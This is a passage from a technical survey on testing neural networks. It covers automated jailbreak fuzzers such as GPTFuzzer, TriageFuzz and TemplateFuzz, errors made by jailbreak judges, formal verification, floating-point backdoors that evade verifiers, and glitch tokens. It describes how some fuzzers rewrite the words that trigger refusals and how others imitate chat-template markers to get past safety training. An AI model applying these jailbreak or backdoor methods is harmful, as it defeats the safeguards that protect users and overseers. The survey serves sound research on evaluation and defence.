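This rule can still select one successful template and its descendants too often. Yu and colleagues therefore arranged the templates in a family tree and applied a similar score at each branch. They also reduced the reward for templates further down the tree and gave the search a 10% chance of stopping early at each step, so that it sometimes returns to an older template.

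The 2024 experiments used 100 questions on which all 77 original templates had failed against both GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B-Chat. With up to 500 queries per question, the fuzzer found a working template for about 97 of the questions on GPT-3.5 and 90 on Llama 2. It needed an average of 225 queries on GPT-3.5 and 345 on Llama 2, and each question cost five or six cents.

They also searched for templates that work on many questions. Trying a template on all 100 questions takes 100 queries, so a budget of 50,000 allows about 500 templates. The best one succeeded on 89% of the questions for GPT-3.5 and 58% for Llama 2. These figures are somewhat inflated because they used the same questions to find the template and to grade it. A separate test took the five best templates from a search on three models and tried them on new questions and other models. For several of these models, including PaLM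 2, at least one of the five templates succeeded on over 80% of the questions, but the templates did much worse on Gemini.

Yu and colleagues also compared guided and unguided seed selection with the same mutations and budget, which most of the coverage studies did not do. On Llama 2, the best template reached 34% when the fuzzer chose seeds at random, 54% with the bandit rule and 58% with the tree. Guidance clearly helps, although the tree's lead over the bandit rule is not much larger than the variation between runs. But the same judge guided the search and graded the results, so part of the gain could come from templates whose replies the judge wrongly scores as successes.

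### Choosing which words to change

Hundreds of queries per question are too many when a service limits requests and suspends accounts. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number by changing only the words most likely to cause a refusal. Its tool, TriageFuzz, finds these words with a surrogate, an open model that runs on the tester's own computer. This works because models tend to refuse the same prompts. When Chen and colleagues ranked prompts by how strongly each model's activations indicated a refusal, the rankings for most pairs of models correlated at close to 0.9.

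The surrogate's attention heads control how much it draws on each earlier token. Chen and colleagues switched the heads off one at a time to find the one that most affected how the surrogate represents prompts it would refuse. They use the weight this head gives each token to estimate how much that token contributes to the refusal. Another language model then rewrites the phrases with the highest weights and leaves most of the prompt unchanged.

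The surrogate also helps estimate how close a failed prompt came to succeeding, which a refusal alone doesn't show. A small classifier uses the surrogate's activations to give each failed prompt a refusal score s between 0 and 1, without using any queries to the target. TriageFuzz then creates new variants of each prompt in proportion to e^(−s/τ), where τ sets how strongly it favours low scores. If τ is 0.3, a prompt that scores 0.2 gets about seven times as many variants as one that scores 0.8.

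With 25 queries per request, TriageFuzz succeeded on 88% to 96% of harmful requests across six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On Llama-3-8B it reached 88%, compared with 48.5% for the best earlier method and 3% for GPTFuzzer, which usually needs far more queries. Its success rates on three commercial models, since replaced by newer ones, were 94% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 80.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

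TriageFuzz can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, which the target is right to answer, because the words that cause a refusal are often the words that make the request harmful. Chen and colleagues instruct the rewriting model to preserve the intent, but an automatic judge alone decides what counts as a success. GPTFuzzer avoids the problem by leaving the question itself unchanged. DeepHunter had the same problem with mutations that ruined the picture.

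### Changing the format around the message

Before a chat model receives a conversation, software puts it into a fixed format called the chat template. Markers in this format separate the developer's standing instructions from the user's messages and show where the model's reply should begin. The chat template is unrelated to GPTFuzzer's templates, which are ordinary text inside the user's message.

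*TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the harmful question unchanged and mutates the format around it. The search starts from the format that the model's developer supplies and alters its five parts: the standing instructions, the earlier conversation, the labels for who is speaking, the separators, and the opening of the reply. Removing the format entirely can also stop a model from refusing, but the model may then produce repetitive nonsense. The search therefore scores each mutant on its success rate and on the model's accuracy in an ordinary multiple-choice exam.

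Shen and colleagues ran 100 rounds on each of 12 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. In each round, they tried one new format on 520 harmful questions, for a total of 52,000 prompts per model. On average, the best single format succeeded on 90.5% of the questions, and the best five together succeeded on 98.2%. The models' exam accuracy fell by about one percentage point. In a smaller test on Llama-2-7B with at most 50 queries per question, TemplateFuzz succeeded on 45 of 50 questions and GPTFuzzer on 8.

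The results on open models are better evidence that safety training is fragile than that the attack is practical, because anyone who can edit an open model's format already has its weights and could retrain it to stop refusing. The attack matters more for commercial models. Their providers control the format, so Shen and colleagues put text that imitates it inside the user's message. In tests with 100 questions and 50 rounds per model, the best five formats together succeeded on between 80% of the questions (GPT-4) and 100% (Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-Reasoner).

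Two different faults could explain this. If the provider's software turns typed text into real markers, the fault is in the code, and the provider can fix it by treating all user input as plain text. If the software keeps typed text separate from real markers and the model still responds to the imitation, the fault is in what the model learned. The two faults need different fixes, but the experiment does not show which one is responsible.

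### When the oracle is another model

A crash is unambiguous, but whether a reply counts as a jailbreak depends partly on the definition. Yu and colleagues count a reply that gives forbidden information as a jailbreak even if it includes a warning. Some judges also rate how specific and convincing the answer is, so vague or useless instructions score low. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compares judges with human labels, counts an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions would not work. Two studies can therefore report different success rates for the same replies even if both judges apply their definitions correctly.

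Judges make mistakes, however. Yu and colleagues labelled 7,700 replies by hand and trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on most of them. On the rest, it wrongly flagged 2.7% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks and missed 5.9% of the real ones. GPT-4, prompted to do the same job, wrongly flagged 8.2% of the failed attempts. But ChatGPT wrote all these replies, in response to prompts made from the original 77 templates. During a search, the judge has to grade other models' replies to new prompts.

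TemplateFuzz uses a faster oracle, a list of words that suggest refusal or compliance. It grades 520 replies in under a second, compared with 24 minutes for a judge model. It correctly identifies 92.7% of successes and wrongly labels 8.0% of failures as successes. Shen and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 88.3%, which cannot be right because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy on successes (92.7%) and on failures (92.0%), so it must lie between the two.

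Independent tests found that judges' error rates vary widely. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. The best, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and checks the reply against each. It wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed jailbreaks in one set and 3.9% in the other. The judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench matched the human labels on 85.5% of the second set, but 35% of the replies it flagged were not jailbreaks. Only 73 of the 330 replies in that set were successful jailbreaks, so there were many more failures it could wrongly flag.

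Missed jailbreaks can be a larger problem than false alarms. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its judge against 600 human-labelled replies from newer models, including Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, and 33% of those about biology. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found that three general chat models prompted to act as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the successful jailbreaks in one set of 596 replies. A classifier trained for the task caught 97%, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was a false alarm.

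*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives the most worrying figures. Its researchers ran several attacks, kept the replies that the judge StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, 5,205 of these (78%) were harmless, though it prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the wrong way round. Four other judges, tested on a balanced selection of the labelled replies, did only slightly better than a coin flip on average. The test was unusually hard because StrongREJECT had already misclassified every harmless reply in it, but a fuzzer's pool likewise consists of cases that its judge has accepted.

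Mu tested a different version of StrongREJECT and found that it agreed with people on 89.5% of one set and 93.0% of the other. This contradicts *A Coin Flip for Safety* less than it seems to. Some of the attacks in that paper made up to 10,000 attempts per question, and almost all of these attempts failed. When successes are that rare, most of the attempts that even a fairly accurate judge marks as successes will be failures.

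### A 5% error rate in a search for rare failures

Suppose a fuzzer sends 10,000 prompts and 1% of them really succeed. The judge catches every success but also flags 5% of the failures:

| | Number of replies |
|---|---|
| Real successes | 100 |
| Failures wrongly flagged (5% of 9,900) | 495 |
| All flagged replies | 595 |

Only 17% of the flagged replies are real successes, and the tester reports a success rate of 5.95%, about six times the true rate. If the judge also missed 23.6% of the real successes, as the leaderboard's judge did, it would flag 571 replies, of which 13% would be real. The fuzzer would discard the other 24 real successes.

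In an ordinary survey, the judge's errors would only make the percentage wrong. A fuzzer also adds the templates that the judge accepts to its pool and mutates them. In this example, about five of every six templates added to the pool don't work.

The judge's errors also make it harder to tell which templates are better. Suppose variants of template A succeed 1% of the time and variants of B 3%. With a 5% false-positive rate, their average rewards are 0.0595 and 0.0785, so B looks only about a third better although it is three times as good. Suppose a template C never works but produces long, confident, empty replies, and the judge wrongly marks 15% of them as successes. C's average reward is 0.15, so the bandit rule will give it most of the queries, and the search will be optimising for the judge's mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* calls this judge hacking and notes that it can happen without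 anyone intending it.

Trying many prompts on each question makes this worse. If each failed attempt had an independent 5% chance of being wrongly judged a success, a model that never failed would appear to have failed on 72% of questions after 25 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁵). Real errors are not independent. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPTFuzzer scored only 3% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 25 queries, so their judge must rarely have mistaken a plain refusal for a success. Judges probably make most of their mistakes on replies that neither refuse nor really help, and a search that gets past refusals will produce more of these replies.

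Chen and colleagues argue that their comparison holds even if the absolute rates are off, because the same judge scored every method. That would follow if every method produced replies that mislead the judge at the same rate. A method that changes the request itself may well produce more of them, and people would have to read a sample to find out.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* and Gao both recommend correcting the reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are real successes. In the example, 5.95% × 0.168 gives the true rate of 1%. But the precision has to be measured for the same attack on the same model. If the true success rate were 10%, the same judge would have a precision of 69%, and using that figure in the example would give a corrected rate of 4.1%, about four times the true rate. The correction also leaves out successes that the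 judge missed. To estimate those, people have to read some of the replies it rejected, which is tedious when nearly all of them are refusals.

### Untested behaviour and repeated findings

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their fuzzer has no equivalent of code coverage, so even a tester with a perfect judge would not know when to stop. AFL can at least report which branches no input has reached. When a prompt fuzzer stops finding failures, the model may be robust, or the mutations may keep producing the same kind of prompt.

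A model that seems to resist jailbreaks in one test can fail in another, as happened with Llama-2-7B-Chat. In 2023, Yu and colleagues tried all 77 original templates on 100 questions. On average, fewer than one template worked per question, and none worked on 46 of the questions. Starting from the five best templates, GPTFuzzer then succeeded on all 46, after an average of 22 queries each. Three years later, Shen and colleagues ran GPTFuzzer for 100 rounds on the same model, and its best template reached a 41.7% success rate. The best mutated chat format reached 95.6%. Testing more prompts in the standard format would never have revealed that weakness, and GPTFuzzer's results gave no sign of it.

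Testers can list topics, languages and parts of the input, and check that they have tried each one. The leaderboard's breakdown by type of harm and TemplateFuzz's five parts of the format are both lists of this kind. These lists are useful, but they cover only what somebody thought to include. They also describe the inputs, and a model may treat two prompts on the same topic very differently.

Counting the weaknesses a search has found is just as hard. When a fuzzer crashes a C program a thousand times, a programmer can fix one line and see how many of the crashes disappear. GPTFuzzer may return hundreds of working templates, but one of its mutations is designed to reword a template without changing its meaning. Yu and colleagues admit that new templates often share expressions and structures with the old ones, and that the tool has trouble finding new kinds of attack. The number of working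 templates therefore depends largely on how long someone runs the fuzzer.

Repairs have the same problem. Yu and colleagues describe a template that worked on one version of GPT-3.5 but failed on the next, which OpenAI had trained to refuse more reliably. After they added some text at the beginning, it worked on both. In another experiment, they gave GPTFuzzer only templates that had failed on every question they tried with Llama 2. Its mutations still succeeded on 21 of the 46 resistant questions. They suggest that the developers may have trained the model against those particular templates. If so, the training blocked the wording but left the weakness in place, and a tester who reran only the original templates would have concluded that the repair had worked.

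## Proving that no failing input exists

When a fuzzer or a gradient search finds no failures, its user can't tell whether the network is robust or the search was too weak. Verification tries to settle this by proving that no failing input exists. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the task this way: given a network Φ, a set X of permitted inputs and a set S of unsafe outputs, show that

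for every x in X, Φ(x) is not in S

Typically, X contains every image in which each pixel differs from the same pixel in a given photograph by at most ε, and S contains every output that would change the photograph's label. There are too many such images to test one at a time, so a verifier has to analyze them as a set. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property.

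### A branch at every unit

Symbolic execution also works on neural networks because each ReLU unit is a two-way branch that either passes on its sum or outputs zero. Fixing the branch every unit takes turns the network into a linear formula, which constraint solvers handle well. For each combination of branches, a verifier can use the solver to search for a permitted input that follows those branches and produces an unsafe output. Any such input is a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exists for any combination, no permitted input can produce an unsafe output.

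Since n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, 300 units allow up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these are impossible for permitted inputs, but the general problem is NP-hard, and every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that can often avoid most of the branching. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear conditions. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the solver temporarily lets a unit's output be inconsistent with its input, fixes these inconsistencies as it goes, and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to.

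Take a network with one input and two ReLU units:

y = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2

The property to prove is that y is at least −0.5, which holds because y rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. To prove it, the solver looks for a violation, y < −0.5. Since x is never negative, the first unit always outputs x and doesn't need to be split into cases. Ignoring the ReLU rule, the solver might propose x = 0 and a second-unit output b of 0.6, which gives y = −0.6. But the second unit's input is then −1, so b should be 0. Setting b to 0 gives y = 0, and keeping b at 0.6 by raising the unit's input to 0.6 gives x = 1.6 and y = 1. Neither repair produces a violation, so the solver splits the second unit into two cases. If x is at most 1, then b = 0 and y = x, which is at least 0. If x is more than 1, then b = x − 1 and y = 1. Neither case allows y < −0.5, so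 the property is proved.

The first large test was ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. Its 45 networks each have five inputs, five outputs and 300 units, and were about ten times the size that earlier methods could analyse. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks with a limit of about two minutes per check. The winning tool settled many of them in about two seconds each.

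### Bounding before branching

Much of this speed comes from calculating cheap bounds first and branching only where the bounds are too loose. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces every number in the network with a range and carries the ranges forward layer by layer. Here is the result for the example, first for the whole range of x and then for each half:

| x | relu(x) | relu(x − 1) | y | Proves y ≥ −0.5? |
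|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | no |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | yes |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | yes |

In the first row, the lower bound of −1 combines relu(x) = 0, which requires x = 0, with relu(x − 1) = 1, which requires x = 2. No x satisfies both, but the intervals don't track that the two units share an input. The bound is sound because y never leaves the range, but it is too loose to prove the property. Splitting at x = 1 tightens the bounds enough to prove it in both halves.

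This procedure is called branch-and-bound. The verifier computes bounds, discards the parts of the problem they settle, splits the rest and repeats. It can split the range of an input, as here, or split on a ReLU unit by treating its active and inactive cases separately. Splitting inputs suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu. An image has thousands of pixels, so verifiers for image classifiers usually split on units instead.

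Better bounds reduce the need for splits. Linear bound propagation, which a method called CROWN uses, bounds each unit with straight lines and so keeps track of how it depends on x. The second unit's input, z = x − 1, runs from −1 to 1. Over that range relu(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, which equals x/2. Therefore

y ≥ x − x/2 = x/2 ≥ 0

and the property follows without any split. For the upper bound on y, the verifier needs a line below relu(z), and αz works for any slope α between 0 and 1. This gives

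y ≤ x − α(x − 1) ≤ 2 − α

With α = 0 the bound is 2, no better than the interval method's, but with α = 1 it is 1, the true maximum. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by following the gradient of the bound. Another, β-CROWN, uses the conditions from each split when computing the bounds. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN combines the two and runs many subproblems in parallel on a graphics processor.

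If the bounds fail to prove a property and the verifier can't or doesn't split further, it returns "unknown", because the network may be unsafe or the bounds may be too loose. Most tools therefore also search for counterexamples directly, often with the gradient attacks used to make adversarial examples.

### What verifiers could settle in 2026

Each question in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The 2026 round ranked 13 tools, up from seven in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Alpha-beta-CROWN won both rounds. In the main track of 2026, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University built it in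 two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

The 94% is flattering, because almost a third of the questions came from a single set of very small networks, and the winner settled all of them. Results on other sets varied a great deal:

| Networks | Size | Questions | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 parameters | 186 | 100% |
| VGG-16, photo classifier | 138 million parameters | 18 | 100% |
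| Residual networks for CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 80% |
| Classifiers trained to be verifiable | convolutional, two widths | 60 | 63% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 200 | 62% |

A network's size is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tools settled all 18 questions about the largest network, although some of those questions allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but were much harder to verify. For a set of networks that read traffic signs and whose weights are mostly limited to 1 and −1, the tools found counterexamples for up to 80% of the questions but did not prove for any question that no counterexample exists.

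The classifiers in the fourth row were trained to give tight bounds as well as right answers, which makes them easier to verify but less accurate. When each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of its range, the best of these networks was provably robust on 66% of the test photographs and classified 84% of the unaltered ones correctly. At 8/255, the highest provably robust share was 35%, and accuracy was below 58%. The 60 questions were deliberately hard. On the full set of 60,000, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, alpha-beta-CROWN left only 5% undecided.

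The scoring discourages guessing. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, so one error cancels 15 correct answers. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, settled 89% of the questions about one set of text classifiers but also gave 86 wrong answers and scored zero for the set. Alpha-beta-CROWN's only mistake in the main track was on SoundnessBench, a set its own team designed with counterexamples that gradient attacks are unlikely to find. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 59 of those 60 questions and Vibecheck settled 53, but the penalty left Vibecheck ahead on that set.

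These penalties cover only some of the errors. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but a false proof is normally discovered only when another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer set, a tool called ACT claimed to prove all 200 properties, while the winner proved 123. The set excluded images for which a gradient attack had already found a counterexample, so there was little chance of catching a false proof. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other sets, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it can verify transformers better than the winner.

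### Transformers and chatbots

Language models are transformers, and their attention heads are difficult to bound because they multiply two quantities that can both vary, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. A head determines how much to draw on an earlier token by multiplying numbers computed from the current token (the query) by numbers computed from the earlier one (the key).

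Suppose a query entry q and a key entry k each lie between −1 and 1. Their product forms a saddle-shaped surface, and a linear verifier has to bound it from above with a plane. One valid upper bound is q − k + 1, but at q = 1 and k = −1 it gives 3, while the product is −1. Another, k − q + 1, is exact at that corner but gives 3 at the opposite one. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) take the lower of the two bounds at each point. The lower of two numbers a and b equals a − relu(a − b), so their tool, BuFFeT, can apply existing methods for bounding ReLU units. It gave tighter results than the best earlier method on most of 1,400 checks. All ten models tested were small classifiers that label text as positive or negative, and Liu, Zhang and Zhao describe transformer verification as still "at a very early stage".

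Work on real language models covers only parts of them. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, bounds how far the output of one attention head in GPT-2 small can move when its inputs change slightly. These bounds are typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN. Ataei also proves that finding the exact worst case for one head is NP-hard if the query can vary, even with two tokens. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies statements about attention in the first two of the same model's 12 layers. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and neither result covers the text it generates.

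Nobody has proved that a chatbot gives no dangerous advice, and faster verifiers alone would not produce a proof. Verification needs a precisely defined set X of inputs. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that if X is every text up to some length, a verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ texts of exactly 20 tokens. A verifier can cover many texts at once if a formal grammar or a logical condition describes them, but no such description exists for every way a person might ask about a medicine. BuFFeT defines a precise set by allowing small changes to the numbers that represent each word, but that set leaves out most rewordings.

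The unsafe set S is even harder to define. A language model outputs scores for one token at a time, but whether advice is dangerous depends on what the whole reply means and who acts on it. A developer could define "dangerous" as whatever a judge model flags, but the judge's mistakes would then carry over to the proof.

A provable property can leave out a lot, as the text classifiers on which NeuralSAT lost its points show. Their creators were concerned about harmful medical advice and about chatbots that deny being machines. A language model reduces a sentence to 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters then sorts it into one of two classes. The property is that every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases falls into the right class. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases and found the property false in 662. Even where the property is true, the proof covers only the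 small network. It doesn't cover paraphrases that land outside the box or what a chatbot would answer.

### Exact proofs and inexact arithmetic

A proof can also fail for a property that is stated precisely. Verifiers usually reason about real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of binary digits, and they round after nearly every step. Consider this sum:

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

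The exact value of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1. In the common 32-bit format, the numbers just above 2²⁴ are 2 apart, so the computer rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴, and subtracting 2²⁴ leaves 0. The answer is 1 with 64-bit numbers, or with 32-bit numbers if the subtraction comes first. A network computes its output through a long chain of such sums, and different engines carry them out in different orders.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to find failing inputs for networks that a verifier had declared robust. Their target was MIPVerify, which is complete in theory, and their attack had three steps:

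1. Take an image for which the verifier can prove robustness, and darken it until the proof only just succeeds.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted variant of that image that comes closest to changing the network's answer.
3. Add random changes of less than a millionth of the pixel range to that variant, run the real network, and keep the changes that bring it closer to a wrong answer.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of computing the same network in PyTorch. They succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. In 18 of these, the variant from the second step was already misclassified before any random changes. The most vulnerable method was a fast way of computing convolutions that rounds less accurately. They succeeded against it on 25 of the 32 CIFAR-10 images. Many of the other attempts failed because the verifier ran out of time in the second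 step.

All these images lie at the edge of what the verifier could prove, and a proof about a typical photograph has more room for rounding error. Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of verifying a slightly larger range of changes than needed, say 0.1, and claiming only 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the rounding error stays within the margin. They seem right when an attacker can choose the network, since the attacker can then make the error as large as they like.

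The second attack targeted CROWN, whose looser bounds had protected it from the first attack because it could not prove robustness for any of the borderline images. This attack used a network with a unit that, in exact arithmetic, never quite becomes active. CROWN correctly proved that the unit's output was always zero, and therefore that the class with a constant score of 10⁻⁷ would always win. When the network actually ran, rounding pushed the unit's output above 10⁻⁷ and changed the answer. Multiplying both scores by 10⁷ at the end would make them look like ordinary scores.

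Some verifiers account for rounding by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the exact answer must lie between them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that this is not enough, because the deployed network may not compute the exact answer. For the three-number sum, a verifier with 64-bit numbers correctly proves that the answer is 1, but a deployed network with 32-bit numbers still gets 0.

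Szász and colleagues used such sums to build backdoors. They gave a handwritten-digit classifier an extra unit that computes a sum like the one above and makes the network misclassify when the answer is 0. The network was 98.11% accurate with 64-bit numbers but 0.11% accurate with 32-bit numbers. They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and every configuration missed a backdoor of this kind.

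Other versions depended on the order of addition. One classifier, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, was 0.11% accurate when it received images one at a time and 98.11% accurate when it received them in batches of ten. All ten configurations detected that backdoor, because their bounds happened to include the bad result. Six missed a second one, which took effect in one of the eight environments tested. All ten missed a third, which adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number and subtracts it again. Adding from left to right gives 512, but if the huge number comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. None of the eight environments used an order that triggered the third backdoor, so this flaw in the proofs has not yet been exploited in practice.

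An attacker must control the weights to plant these backdoors, so they threaten a company that accepts a stranger's network because a verifier approved it. They are less relevant to a developer who trains and verifies a network in-house. That developer mainly has to worry about borderline cases like those in Jia and Rinard's first attack.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) uses the term "implementation gap" for the difference between a network's mathematical definition and the program that runs it. One way to close the gap is to make the verifier follow the deployed network's precision, rounding and order of operations exactly. Szász and colleagues prove that this makes interval bounds sound, but only for that setup. Many deployments don't fix the order, and finding the order that gives the worst result is probably NP-hard. Another way is to use integers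 or similarly coarse numbers, which computers can add in any order without changing the result. A third is to verify the program itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) does this for networks written in C, with a benchmark of 912 examples that have up to 170,000 parameters.

Rounding also makes it harder to judge results in the competition. In earlier rounds, VNN-COMP accepted a counterexample if it satisfied the conditions to within a small tolerance. Suppose the network is y = x, the permitted inputs run from 0 to 1, and the property is that y never exceeds 1. The property is true, but a tool could submit x = 1.00005 as a counterexample, and it would fall within the tolerance. One tool could then prove the property while another submitted this counterexample, and both could count as correct under the rules.

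In 2026, the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted inputs. They ran each one through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard inference engine, and checked whether the output broke the property. If it clearly did, the tool that submitted the counterexample got its points, and any tool that had claimed a proof lost points. If the output came within 0.0001 of breaking the property, the submitting tool still got its points, but the organisers did not penalise the others.

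The new rule prevents tools from winning by using inputs that aren't permitted. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot settle every borderline case, because the reference engine also rounds and a different engine might give the opposite verdict. In the longer term, they want tools to submit their proofs in a form that a separate program can check. That would expose bugs in the verifiers, but a proof about exact arithmetic could pass the check and still be wrong about the network as it actually runs.

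## Inspecting vocabularies and weights for defects

A reverse engineer who opens a compiled program can list its text strings, find code that nothing calls, and trace a crash back to the instructions that caused it. Someone who downloads a language model can do some of the same work. The download usually includes the tokenizer's vocabulary and the chat template, which are readable, and the weights, which are billions of unlabelled numbers. A few of the weights have a known purpose, and inspecting those can reveal a defect before anyone runs the model.

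### Tokens that the model never learned

Embeddings are the weights with the plainest purpose. They form a table with one row of learned values per token, which the network looks up for each token. Developers create the vocabulary and fill in the table in separate steps, and the two don't always match.

The first step builds the tokenizer, usually by byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a sample of text, and makes that pair a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough. For example, it may merge "t" and "h" into "th", then "th" and "e" into "the". If the sample includes a forum where a few people post constantly, their user names may become tokens. The second step trains the model, often on a different and much larger body of text. If that text leaves out the forum, the names never appear, and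 training never gives their embedding rows useful values.

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins came across the best-known example in early 2023. While grouping GPT tokens by their embeddings, they noticed odd strings near the centre of the whole collection. One was "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user who posted in a forum where people count upwards together. OpenAI's models of the time could not repeat it. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that text-davinci-003 answered "Distribute" when asked to repeat the string.

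People now call such strings glitch tokens. *Glitch Token Catalog*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces all but two of the unexplained ones in GPT-2's vocabulary to their sources in a public recreation of GPT-2's training data.

### Finding them in the embedding table

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) turned this chance discovery into a systematic search. Many models have separate embedding tables for input and output, and an untrained token leaves a different trace in each.

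A row in the input table gets useful updates only when its token appears in the training text. Many developers apply weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, so the row of an unseen token drifts towards zero. Without weight decay, the row stays at its starting values, which are typically small. A row with an unusually small norm is therefore a sign that its token rarely or never appeared in training.

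In the output table, every row changes at every step, because training lowers the scores of all the tokens that were not the right answer. A token that is never the right answer gets much the same push each time, so the rows of untrained tokens end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the rows of tokens they know to be unused, such as placeholders, to get a reference direction u. For each row e they compute

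distance = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|)

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Suppose u is (1, 0). A token whose row is (2.4, 0.7) has a distance of 1 − 2.4/2.5 = 0.04 and looks untrained. A token whose row is (0.6, 0.8) has a distance of 1 − 0.6/1 = 0.4 and looks normal. For models that use a single table for both input and output, Land and Bartolo rely on this distance alone.

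Neither measure proves that a token misbehaves, so the researchers test the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary on the running model. For each token, the prompts set up a repetition that would make an ordinary token very likely to come next. If the token's probability stays below 1% on every prompt, they count the defect as confirmed.

In a check on OLMo, an open model whose training data is public, both kinds of measure closely tracked how often each token appeared in the data. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191 as bad. Testing only the top 2%, ranked from the weights alone, confirmed 175 of those, or about 92%.

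The results for other models varied widely:

| Model | Vocabulary | Candidates tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |

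(The main results give 178 for OLMo, and the validation test gives 175.)

The first four rows come close to a controlled experiment. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has three times as many confirmed tokens, including SolidGoldMagikarp, which is not among GPT-2's. GPT-NeoX has a tokenizer built from the same collection of text that trained the model, and it has only ten. OLMo uses GPT-NeoX's tokenizer with other training data and has almost eighteen times as many. The models differ in other ways too, but this is good evidence that the mismatch between tokenizer and training data is the cause. Neither the tokenizer nor the training procedure is faulty by itself.

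Byte-pair encoding also creates some of these tokens as leftovers, because it builds long tokens from shorter ones and keeps the shorter ones in the vocabulary. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary contains both "TheNitromeFan" and the fragment "TheNitrome", which hardly ever occurs without "Fan" after it.

The same inspection found ordinary bugs. In Google's Gemma models, some tokens for HTML tags could never occur because an earlier stage of the tokenizer split the tags into pieces. After Land and Bartolo reported the bug, Google's team released a fix that didn't require retraining.

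### Other searches for glitch tokens

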